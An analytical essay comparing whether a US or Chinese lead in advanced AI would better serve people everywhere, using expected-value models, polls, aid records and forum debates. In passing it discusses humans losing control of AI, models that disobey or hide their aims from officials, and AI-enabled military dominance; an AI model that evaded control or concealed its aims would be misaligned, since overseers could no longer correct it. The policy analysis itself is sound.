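Most governments try to look after their own citizens to some extent. Suppose the leading state charges the rest of the world high prices for medical AI. Each of its 340 million citizens gains $1,000, and each of the other 7.9 billion people loses $100, partly because some of them go without treatment. The citizens gain $340 billion and everyone else loses $790 billion, so the policy benefits the nation but causes a net loss of $450 billion if everyone's interests count equally.

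An honest, competent and democratic government could adopt this policy, and its voters would have good reason to re-elect it. The dollar figures probably understate the harm, because losing $100 is much worse for someone who lives on $1,000 a year than for someone who lives on $50,000.

The forum post *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to* asks which humans would be taken care of after a transition to advanced AI. American companies might oppose the taxes needed to pay everyone a basic income, while the Chinese government has made "common prosperity" a stated goal and has limited the power of billionaires before. These considerations are relevant to Americans and Chinese people, but a Kenyan would want to know whether either government's generosity would extend to people outside its borders.

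Future people count as well. A short lead mostly affects people alive now, but a permanent one would affect everyone born afterwards. Equal concern gives no reason to discount their interests just because they don't exist yet. Animals can suffer, so their interest in not suffering counts too. Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own, would also count. Nobody knows whether they will ever exist, but there could be very many of them.

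Including future people and digital minds can greatly change the comparison. According to *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, another forum post, most people in a future controlled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), whether biological or digital, would probably be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the party may have brutally assimilated minorities. If there are trillions of future beings, this century's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs would be a deep tragedy but a small part of the total.

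The arithmetic may be right, but the persecution is also evidence of how the party treats people who are in its way. If it would treat future dissenters or digital minds similarly, the harm would grow with the population. But very little is known about how states would treat digital minds, so including them probably makes the comparison less certain without clearly favouring any state.

### Conduct at home and conduct abroad

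Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists the actors he would most fear having powerful AI and puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Nathan Robinson replies in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (Current Affairs) that "authoritarian" describes how a government behaves at home, while its threat to other countries depends on whether it is aggressive. He thinks the United States has by far the worse record of aggression. *China Derangement Syndrome* denies that China is an aggressive nation at all.

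Robinson's distinction is sound, and people who compare "democracies" with "autocracies" often ignore it. But he uses it to ask why the United States should fear China. To someone who cares equally about everyone, repression within China matters even if it never crosses a border, because about one person in six lives there. Robinson notes that Amodei himself expects Chinese people to suffer most from the party's use of AI, as if this weakened the case against the party. It does weaken the case that China threatens Americans, but not the case that its government could do great harm with AI.

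However, harm inside China only affects the choice between leaders if it depends on who leads. A Chinese government a year behind the United States could still use AI to watch its own citizens. Amodei accepts that several powers, none of them able to defeat the others, could each repress their own people. If repression in China would be equally bad under either country's lead, it gives no reason to prefer one lead to the other. A supporter who counts it in favor of an American lead therefore has to explain how that lead would help Chinese citizens. Amodei's answer is that a democratic coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. It might, but the means of doing so could be dangerous.

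Amodei also gives a reason to expect repression to spread. Besides freeing autocrats from relying on human staff, much better AI could let a state overpower other countries, in what he thinks would be like a war between humans and mice. Together, these two changes could produce a global totalitarian dictatorship.

This establishes that a repressive government with unmatched power could extend abroad what it does at home, but not that it would. That depends largely on why it represses people. The post on a CCP-dominated future suggests that rulers need harsh repression only while they fear losing power, so a completely secure party might ease it. But if the party wants people to think alike as an end in itself, more power would let it pursue that aim more widely. Fear could also lead a government to repress people abroad, because exiles and foreign newspapers can seem threatening. Amodei's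 reply therefore supports treating repression at home as a warning sign for foreigners, but a stronger conclusion would need evidence about the particular government.

A free country won't necessarily extend its domestic freedoms to everyone else. A democratic government treats its citizens well partly because they can vote it out of office or take it to court, and foreigners usually can't do either. Athens was a democracy, at least for its male citizens, when it destroyed Melos. The most useful evidence of a state's benevolence is probably how it treats people who have no power over it, such as prisoners, unpopular minorities and the inhabitants of weak countries.

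### Competence, restraint and giving up power

A state with good aims can do terrible harm through incompetence. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials anxious to please Mao Zedong reported harvests that did not exist. The government took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Capable AI could make such mistakes less likely by giving rulers accurate information, if they are willing to hear it. But it would help a government with bad aims just as much and make it more dangerous, so competence cannot substitute for good aims.

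Institutions such as courts, legislatures and a free press can make a state behave better than its rulers would like. Amodei worries that small groups could use AI to get round these institutions, and notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and wants especially close oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

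These limits would mainly protect a democracy's own citizens, although Amodei also wants an international taboo against the worst abuses. To count towards benevolence as premise 3 requires, restraint has to cover what the government does to foreigners. It also has to work when no soldier or clerk is left to refuse an order.

Finally, a benevolent state would share its power, or give some of it up, when this was better for people everywhere. It is hard to know in advance whether a state would. Mearsheimer's interviewer suggested that Mikhail Gorbachev had shown the Soviet Union's good intentions by cutting the forces it would have needed for a surprise attack. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union was an economic and political "basket case" that collapsed, so the episode reflected its capabilities much more than its intentions. Whoever is right about Gorbachev, a state gives little evidence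 of good will by surrendering what it could not have kept, and would give better evidence by giving up an advantage while it was still strong.

### When nobody can take the lead away

So far we have treated a state as if it had a single character, but governments change. Suppose that State A has a good government, worth 90 to people everywhere, with probability 0.6, and a bad one, worth 20, with probability 0.4. State B is always worth 55. The average for A is

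0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62.

A is therefore better than B on average. If A's governments are replaced from time to time, and rivals can catch up when one of those governments behaves badly, the world gets something like this average over time.

Now suppose A's lead becomes permanent, along with whichever government is in office at the time. The expected value is still 62, but people will get either 90 or 20 permanently. If the government is bad, they would have been much better off with B. Someone who cares only about expected value should still choose A, but someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes might reasonably choose B.

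But a bad government is more likely than a good one to try to make its rule permanent, and this can reverse even the comparison of expected values. Suppose that each bad government has a one-in-ten chance of entrenching itself forever, while good governments always leave office when they lose an election. A then has a 4% chance per term of falling permanently under a bad government. By the sixth term, A's expected value has dropped to about 54, slightly below B's. After 25 terms, the chance that a bad government has entrenched itself is 64%, and A's expected value is about 35. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good government's willingness to give up office, which is part of what makes it good, also means that a worse government may inherit the lead.

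The timing of a lead also matters. The post about which humans would be taken care of raises the question of which American party, and which Chinese faction, would be in power during takeoff, the period when AI systems might improve very quickly. If that period determines the future, A's government at the time matters much more than its average over a century. With the values above, A is better than B only if the chance that A has a good government then is more than one half.

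Friendly countries should not assume that their ties with A will protect them. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, Waltz argues that without an external authority, a state can't be sure today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy. The American lead is now a matter of months, so other states can still respond if a friend turns hostile, and the durability of its benevolence matters less. Durability matters more as a decisive strategic advantage becomes more likely.

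### Three rulers and Deng Xiaoping

A kindly despot cares about people everywhere and has nobody to stop him from helping them. He could do more good in a year than a cautious democracy does in ten. But he will eventually die or change his mind, and nothing ensures that his successor will be like him. So his state may be benevolent now but not durably benevolent. Separately, some people think it is wrong for anyone to be subject to such a ruler, however kind he is.

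A selfish ruler constrained by law may be preferable. Suppose he wants to rob foreigners, but the courts would stop him and the legislature controls public spending. The state can still count as benevolent because its institutions produce good effects despite his motives. It counts only if the law protects foreigners as well as citizens and would still constrain him when he had AI systems to carry out his orders.

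Suppose an incompetent ruler wants everyone to flourish but bans a safe vaccine because he has misunderstood a trial, and thousands of people die. He deserves less blame than a tyrant, but that is no reason to want his state to lead.

Real rulers are harder to classify. In one forum discussion about whether it matters which country first develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the original poster claimed that Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms from the late 1970s, allowed more freedom than self-interest could readily explain. A critic pointed out that Deng approved the crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters in 1989, and thought that incentives explained most of the reforms. After the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, the party badly needed economic results to stay in power, and Deng needed them to defeat Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng. Another participant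 added that selling state assets cheaply to officials helped Deng win support within the party.

The more generous view of Deng has some merit. In 1992, when he was old and no longer held any top office, he toured southern China to defend the economic reforms against conservatives in the party. He may have been protecting his legacy, but it is at least as plausible that he thought the reforms were good for the country. Most likely he had both motives, and the same policies usually served both. But in 1989, when political freedom conflicted with the party's hold on power, he chose to keep the party in power.

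The same participant thought Mao's actions were harder to explain by self-interest than Deng's, because late in life, when nobody could threaten his power, Mao still encouraged radical workers and students to attack the party's own officials. If so, the more idealistic ruler did far more harm, which is a good reason not to define benevolence by motives.

Deng's motives would still matter when predicting what a similar government would do with an unmatched lead. If he let people prosper because the party needed growth to survive, rather than because he wanted them to prosper, a party that AI had made secure would no longer have that reason. Whatever his motives, his reforms could outlast him only if his successors kept them. China under Deng limited its president to two terms, and the party abolished that limit in 2018.

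### The definition

A state is benevolent to the extent that its aims and institutions dispose it to use power for the good of all affected people, including foreigners. Its benevolence is durable if it would survive a change of government and the loss of every outside check. Premise 3 requires comparing what each state would do with a lead, which may differ from how it behaves now.

State A is durably more benevolent than its rival R if and only if two conditions hold. First, the expected good of all affected people, present and future, would be greater if A held the lead than if R did, because of the two states' aims and institutions. Second, it would still be greater if no other state could check the leader. Everyone's interests count equally, and each government that A or R might come to have is weighted by how likely it is and how long it could stay in power.

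## Evidence on which state would use a lead best

No state has yet had a large lead in advanced AI, so nobody can test premise 3 by observing how states use one. Anyone who claims that the United States or China would use such a lead better has to infer it from evidence such as how each government behaves now, what its citizens value and how it has treated foreigners.

### An Australian's comparison

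*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay from October 2025, is one of the few attempts to compare Chinese-led and American-led AI futures at length from outside both countries. The writer, an Australian, has many American friends and has spent more time in the United States than in China, and he asks whether he supports an American lead simply because of these ties. He judges each future mainly by the welfare of everyone who would live in it. He says that people who value democracy or human rights for their own sake should rate a Chinese-led future considerably lower than he does.

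He is fairly optimistic about welfare under the Chinese Communist Party, partly because a party that could stop any violent rebellion with tiny drones might ease its repression. Central planning has usually produced less innovation than markets, but he thinks superintelligence might narrow the gap and would probably prevent another Great Leap Forward. His argument about repression is the weakest. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched.

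One reader checked the welfare claim against the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives. China scored 5.92 and came 68th of 147 countries, behind Taiwan at 6.67 but ahead of several poorer democracies. Another reader noted that China came top in a 2023 poll by the research company Ipsos, but changed his mind when he learned that Ipsos had surveyed people only online and so missed much of the rural poor. These figures make it plausible that life under the party can be tolerable for most Chinese people. They don't show how the party would treat Kenyans, or anyone whose work it no longer needed.

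The author's main reason for preferring an American lead is moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and his impression is that most of these changes began in the West. He expects the best possible future to need many more such changes, and the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous if humanity eventually settles other star systems. A pluralistic society could keep discovering its mistakes, while a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would probably leave power with one or a few leaders. He blames the system of government for this, not Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of the culture and does far better on liberalism and pluralism.

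The argument needs an independent standard of moral progress. The author says the schools of thought he finds most convincing, including utilitarianism, are more prominent in the West, but someone raised in another tradition could say the same about her own. One reader questioned the history, citing Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by the general good and emphasised human equality. When another asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, the author said this was largely an impression and that he had no particular expertise on China.

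The point about pluralism is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which moral views are correct. But it assumes that the United States would still be pluralistic after gaining a large lead. The author accepts that American democracy could deteriorate and that AI might make this worse, but replies that a risk of autocracy is better than an existing autocracy. That is true if the two autocracies would be equally bad. One reader thought that outcomes would vary more under an American lead, so the very worst ones might be more likely. The author was fairly confident that an American lead would be better by his values, but quite unsure how much better.

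### Generosity and cruelty

The essay mentions a ranking of 24 major countries by charitable giving, in which China came last at 0.03% of GDP, compared with 1.44% in the United States. The author puts little weight on this because the two countries' cultures and economies are so different and the Nordic countries also score fairly low. A reader who had asked Chinese acquaintances to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, said they usually replied that this was the local government's job. The figures also count gifts to one's own church the same as gifts to strangers abroad. They are therefore poor evidence of how much people in either country care about foreigners, and even weaker evidence of how either government would use a lead.

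Another reader leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future because they thought the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment was more common in the West. Rulers who held that belief and controlled digital minds could cause suffering on a vast scale. A researcher replied with data from a survey in several countries, which included statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans, even though most Chinese people are not religious.

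The quality of the data is open to dispute. The survey team kept 1,084 of 2,980 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves. The first reader had found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. That table turned out to include the removed participants. Without them, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the remaining answers from China were probably less reliable too.

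The team replied that careless answers could not easily produce the main result. To count as a consistent endorser, a respondent had to agree with the statement about hell, say that at least 1% of people deserve such punishment, and choose "forever" from 11 possible durations. Someone ticking boxes at random would choose "forever" only about one time in 11. The result also hardly changed when the team included the participants it had excluded, so the filter didn't create the result. But the filter may still have missed some careless respondents. "Forever" was the last option, so anyone who always ticked the last box would have chosen it.

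Even if the figures are accurate, the countries differ by only a few percentage points, and sampling error could account for much of that because the 1,084 respondents were spread across several countries. The survey does seem to undermine the claim that a wish for eternal punishment is mainly a Western problem. It gives little reason to prefer either state, because the effects of a lead would depend on whether people with such views could gain control of the government and whether anyone could overrule them.

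### Which government would stop in time

A state might use a lead badly by losing control of the AI systems that gave it the lead. *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a forum question, doubts that the United States is the likelier of the two to shut down a profitable and popular project for everyone's sake. One reply says that people who fear a Chinese victory are usually worried about something else, namely that China would make less of the future if humans stayed in control. Both considerations matter. If p is the chance that humans lose control, V is the value of the future if they don't, and losing control counts as zero, then

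expected value = (1 − p) × V.

Suppose V is 80 under an American lead and 60 under a Chinese one. If China's p is 10%, its lead has an expected value of 54, and an American lead is better only if America's p is below 32.5%. If America's p is higher than that, a Chinese lead is better even though V is lower under it.

An essay posted on another forum in June 2026 argues that China's p may well be lower. The essay, by a citizen of an American ally, starts from a remark by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. If AI companies build what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", the Chinese Communist Party, which is obsessed with keeping power, might see it as an invasion. On this view, people who think poorly of the party's motives have more reason to trust it to stop an AI system that nobody can control.

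The essay gives several signs that Beijing already puts other goals ahead of speed. China was refusing Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington had lifted its ban on selling them. Chinese courts had protected workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI, and the government was publicising the rulings. Private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the highest estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, China's total is only about a quarter of the American figure. By contrast, American companies had ignored a 2023 public letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

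All of these signs have other explanations. Refusing foreign chips protects China's own chip industry, as the essay acknowledges. The court rulings may come from a fear of unrest among the unemployed, and low investment may reflect a shortage of capital. The signs show that the party will accept slower progress to get something it wants, but not that it would give up a large lead because of a danger its own scientists still disputed. One reader added that AI might enforce ideological conformity better than human officials can, which would give the party a strong reason to keep developing it.

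The party's fear of losing control also applies to only some of the dangers, such as a model that disobeys. It gives the party no reason to stop an obedient model from attacking computers in Kenya.

A government can only stop a danger it knows about. The June essay cites Chernobyl and suggests that Chinese officials might hide a problem to avoid blame. It also suggests that a worried engineer would have to tell the party privately, since the state has punished people for publicising real problems. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* similarly cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another says that China had no equivalent of the American groups that test AI for dangerous abilities, and knew of no Chinese researcher who had resigned in protest over safety. But a third commenter in that 2025 discussion cites a 2024 report on Chinese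 AI safety, which found real debate there, sometimes including the risk of human extinction.

The American government has since been less passive than the June essay suggests. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, reports that the White House feared what Claude Mythos could do in cyber attacks and so created a system of approval for frontier models that is in effect compulsory. A founder of Z.ai has predicted that China will have a comparable model by the end of the year, and ChinaTalk asks whether Beijing will license it, lock it down or "let it rip". Beijing's decision will be better evidence than anything in either essay, because both governments will have faced much the same danger. However, officials may not see any sign that a model is hiding its aims, as they can when a model breaks into computers.

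The size of a country's lead probably also affects how cautious it is. The Australian author argues that because China is now behind, any Chinese lead would be narrow, and both countries would race recklessly. He thinks the United States could get far enough ahead to pause for three months without losing its lead, though he isn't sure it would. This is a reason to prefer a large American lead to a small Chinese one, but it doesn't show that American officials are more careful.

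### How each state has treated foreigners

In another forum discussion, one participant observed that a person who lives far from both countries is more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. China's last full-scale war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, and since then the United States has invaded Iraq and fought for 20 years in Afghanistan. But another participant asked whether China has been more peaceful because of its culture or because it has been weaker. The record cannot settle this, because China has never been able to fight on the other side of the world as the United States can. A large lead in AI might give it that ability.

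Cases where each state already had overwhelming power are therefore useful evidence. Commenters cite Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong as places where people could not effectively resist Beijing, and in all of them the party put its control ahead of what many local people wanted. These cases are strong evidence of how the party treats people it regards as its own subjects, but weaker evidence of how it would treat distant countries it has no wish to govern. The comparable American cases are mostly abroad, including several small Latin American countries where Washington helped remove governments it disliked.

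Supporters of an American lead have also indicated how they would use it. *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes three fears people may have about losing to China: that China would overthrow Western governments, that its model would become more popular around the world, or that its government would become too strong for the West to overthrow. Anyone with the third fear hopes for a lead that could bring down the Chinese government. Chinese people might be better off in the end, but a Chinese citizen would reasonably want to know how many of them would die in the process.

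Aid is a more direct test of concern for foreigners, because people in poor countries can do little for the donor in return. For decades the United States paid for HIV treatment and malaria control abroad, which together saved millions of lives. In 2025 it closed USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. Projections put the extra deaths by 2030 in the millions. They mostly assume that the past relationship between aid and death rates will continue, so they may be too high if other donors and the affected governments replace some of the lost funding.

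China had much less aid of this kind to cut, since it has mainly lent money for infrastructure. It would be odd to rank China above the United States just because it never started giving aid on that scale. An impartial comparison has to count both the lives that American aid saved and those lost when it was withdrawn. The episode is mostly evidence about how durable American benevolence would be if the United States held a lead. One administration ended within months the aid that presidents of both parties had built up, and the people who depended on it had no vote.

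Attitudes may also differ between the two countries. An American who discussed foreign policy with people in China found that they were usually confused about what policy a country could have other than putting itself first, whereas "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals. This evidence comes from only a few conversations, but if the difference is real, foreigners have more allies inside the United States than inside China, although those allies did not prevent the aid cuts.

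### What people elsewhere think

Foreigners' opinions are useful because the leading state would affect foreigners, who cannot vote in it. In the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. According to *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 53% across the countries trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust among the EU's own members explains little of its result, since the median in countries outside the EU was still 48%.

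The order was different a year later, in another set of countries. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 countries, most of them middle-income, and reports that a median of 43% trust China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The United States was ahead of both the others only in the Philippines. The two results don't show a trend, because the earlier survey included many rich countries and people in middle-income countries tend to like China more. The answer depends heavily on who is asked, and surveys of mostly rich countries can misrepresent world opinion.

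General opinion of the two powers has changed more clearly. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, report interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries. In the 20 countries Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. A companion report by Pew Research Center (2026) finds that people view China more positively than the United States in 25 of the 36 countries. Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, thinks this reflects American decline more than a surge in China's appeal, and the US share did fall by more than China's rose, which supports him. Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, describes a different poll in which trust in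 both had fallen.

These medians count countries equally, though we owe equal concern to people. Singapore, with about six million people, affects the median as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. India is one of only six countries in the survey where the United States is more popular than China, so weighting the results by population would improve the United States' standing relative to China.

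Several of the survey questions bear more directly on premise 3 than general favourability does. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said this of China. Among South Africans, 64% thought that China takes account of the interests of countries like theirs, compared with 42% for the United States. The United States still does better on personal freedoms. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39% said that the US government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26% for China. But in Sweden the US figure has fallen from 61% to 27% since 2021, and Schulman and colleagues found falls in nearly every country.

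Most poll respondents have probably never studied either country's rules on AI, and their answers seem to follow their general feelings about the country. In Peru, 57% of those who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Opinion can also change quickly with a new president, whereas a large lead might outlast several. So the polls are weak evidence of what either state would do with a lead, but better evidence against the assumption that the rest of the world would obviously prefer one of them.

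### If the most benevolent state cannot lead

The most benevolent state may be neither the United States nor China. Rankings of rich countries by how their policies affect poor ones usually put Sweden and other northern European states near the top, and the United States well below them. These rankings typically count trade, migration and emissions as well as aid, and adjust for country size. The European Union also came first in the 2025 poll. But all three companies at the frontier are American, and neither Sweden nor the EU has a realistic chance of overtaking both the United States and China in the next few years.

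Sweden also might not stay benevolent if it could lead. It has treated foreigners well during a long period when it could not have conquered anyone, but when it was a great power in the seventeenth century, it fought for an empire around the Baltic. We know more about how the United States behaves with great power, and some of what we know is bad, so the comparison may make the United States look worse relative to Sweden than it is. Some traits, such as a large military budget or a willingness to put other people at risk, might make a state both more likely to lead and less benevolent.

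Suppose the EU would still use a lead best. Give its lead a value of 90, an American lead 60 and a Chinese lead 40, and suppose the United States has a 70% chance of leading and China 30%. The expected value is then 54. If a great effort raised the EU's chance from zero to one in a thousand, reducing the other two chances proportionally, the gain would be 0.001 × (90 − 54), or less than 0.04. Shifting five percentage points of probability from China to the United States would gain 0.05 × (60 − 40) = 1. The EU's greater benevolence therefore hardly affects whose lead an impartial person should support, because she can do almost nothing to make the EU lead.

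Premise 3 compares State A only with its rivals, so the argument can still favour the United States as the best of the states able to lead. But other states may also be able to influence how a lead is used. If Europeans could persuade the United States to use its lead somewhat better, raising its value from 60 to 65, the gain would be 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, more than three times the gain from the five-point shift. They have some leverage, since the Netherlands controls the export of machines that American chip designers depend on. A benevolent state that cannot win may do more good by keeping such leverage than by trying to build the best model, and probably more than by simply helping the United States to win.

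A coalition of democracies might combine American capabilities with other countries' restraint. Anthropic writes of a lead for "the US and its allies", and people who distrust a single government may find this more attractive. But if the most capable models ran in American data centres under American law, a president could use them without asking the allies, and the coalition would be about as benevolent as the United States. It would be more benevolent only if the other members could withhold something the United States needed. Even then, a coalition of rich countries might readily agree to share the gains among themselves while charging everyone else. In half of the 12 mostly middle-income countries in the 2026 poll, people trusted their own government to regulate AI more than they trusted China, the United States or the EU.

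## What supporting a lead involves, and when its gains exceed its risks

Someone convinced that the United States would use a lead better than China still has to decide what to do about it. Premise 4 requires that supporting state A makes its lead more likely, that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that no available option is better. A vote for a cautious senator and a crash programme to build superintelligence could both count as support for an American lead, so the premise may hold for only one of them.

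### How large a lead

A lead of a few months is mainly useful for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current American lead at about six and a half months, so in principle American developers could spend three months fixing a dangerous fault and still release the repaired model first.

A longer lead would also give a state influence over standards, such as how thoroughly developers must test their models and what governments may do with them. Some of this influence comes from sales. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that the US government rushed to make a counter-offer. Egypt probably gets better terms from two bidders than from one, so an impartial supporter can't assume people everywhere gain when one country wins all the contracts.

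Military superiority means that a state's forces could defeat any rival's in a war, perhaps with AI-driven drones or with cyber attacks that the rival cannot repel. The rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would make such a war very dangerous to start. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give a state complete military dominance only if AI could also defeat nuclear weapons and advanced so suddenly that other states had no time to match or stop it.

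*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why some people think a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage. They expect that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest, so the gap will keep widening. The paper also describes another view, that AI will replace much human labour but never let one state overpower the rest, so a lead would affect how rich countries are but not whether they stay independent.

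The larger the lead, the more it matters whether the leader is benevolent, and the more it costs to be wrong about this. Suppose the future is worth 60 to people everywhere if nobody leads. With a margin of a few months, a benevolent leader might raise this to 63 and a selfish one might lower it to 58. With a decisive strategic advantage, a benevolent leader might raise it to 90 and a tyrannical one might lower it to 10. Someone who is 60% sure that A is benevolent should expect the small margin to add

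0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1,

and the decisive advantage to add

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2.

She should support the small lead and oppose the large one, although her opinion of A is the same in both cases. A decisive lead would be worth supporting only if she were more than 62.5% sure of A. At 90%, she would expect to gain far more from it than from the small lead (22 against 2.5). The threshold is above one half only because I have assumed that a tyrant with unlimited power could do more harm than a good government could do good. Someone who rejects that assumption would need less confidence, but she would still have much more to lose from a mistake about a large lead than about a small one.

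### Leading in what

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks people who want America to lead in AI to say what it should lead in. He was replying to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he lists a dozen things a country could lead in, including cyber attack, cyber defence, robotics, scientific discovery and technical education, and different countries could lead in each. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. A country whose model scores highly on benchmarks also still needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains to build drones.

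He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another. If Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage whatever the leaderboards showed. He would ask whether a claimed lead works outside the benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next model release.

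These are good questions for an impartial supporter too, because the answers help show who would benefit. A lead in finding and repairing software flaws helps people in every country if the leader shares the repairs, while a lead in exploiting the flaws helps only the state that holds it. She could therefore support a lead in repair but not in exploitation, unless the same model does both.

One objection is that general capability feeds into nearly everything on Bauschard's list, since a model that is better at research would also help to design better drones and factories. Bauschard responds by asking why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. He accuses Amodei of fearing disobedient AI in general but imagining obedient AI whenever he writes about China. This isn't quite fair, because in a passage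 Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

### Voting, working, restricting chips and racing

Voting for a candidate because of his AI policy takes almost no effort and provokes nobody, but it has a tiny effect and also supports the candidate's other policies.

Working for a developer can have a larger effect, but how large depends on what would have happened otherwise. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but he thinks other companies' models would keep improving even if he slacked off. He says he chose DeepSeek because he wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. That is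 an impartial reason for working on the other side. If one engineer joins Anthropic to keep China behind and another joins DeepSeek to keep Anthropic from controlling AI, neither country's chance of leading changes much, but AI advances faster in both. An engineer who works on model safety may do more good, especially if her company publishes its safety methods, because those methods can reduce the danger whichever country is ahead.

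Restricting chip exports slows the rival down without speeding up the leader. It also exploits America's largest advantage, which is AI computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. But China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Restrictions also delay useful AI for China's 1.4 billion people, which someone with equal concern for everyone has to count as a harm, even though an American official may not have to.

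Racing means trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, as fast as possible. It is the most dangerous way to support a lead, and it may extend the lead less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data cheaply a few months after it comes out. The article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of it.

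If this is right, an American company that advances faster also helps Chinese companies advance faster. Stopping distillation would widen the gap without speeding up the frontier, so it is probably a much safer way to support a lead.

### A test for premise 4

The inequality in the first section, d × (V(A) − V(R)) > C, puts every cost into a single term. The most important cost is probably the added risk of a catastrophe that would ruin the future whoever was ahead, such as a nuclear war or the loss of human control over AI. Let r be the chance of such a catastrophe, which we value at 0, and let p be the chance that A leads if it doesn't happen. Call A's strongest rival B. The expected value of the future is then

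(1 − r) × [p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B)].

Suppose V(A) is 80, V(B) is 50, p is 0.70 and r is 0.10. The average in the brackets is 71, so the expected value is 0.9 × 71 = 63.9. If a policy raises p to 0.72 and r stays the same, the average rises to 71.6 and the expected value to 64.44, a gain of 0.54.

But the policy may also increase r. It breaks even when

(1 − r) × 71.6 = 63.9,

which gives r ≈ 0.1075. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.75 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

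The limit is much lower if the rival is nearly as good. With V(B) at 74, the policy raises the average only from 78.2 to 78.32, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.14 points to r. A is still better than B, and the policy helps A just as much as before, but the acceptable increase in risk has fallen by more than four-fifths.

These numbers are illustrative. A risk of 10% is plausible, since Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone higher than that. Other people think it is far lower. Nobody can estimate r to within one percentage point, let alone a seventh of one, so we can't tell whether a particular policy passes the test. But the test does show that if a policy could plausibly raise r, a supporter needs very good reason to think the increase is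 small. A policy that probably lowers r, such as protecting models from theft, is easier to justify.

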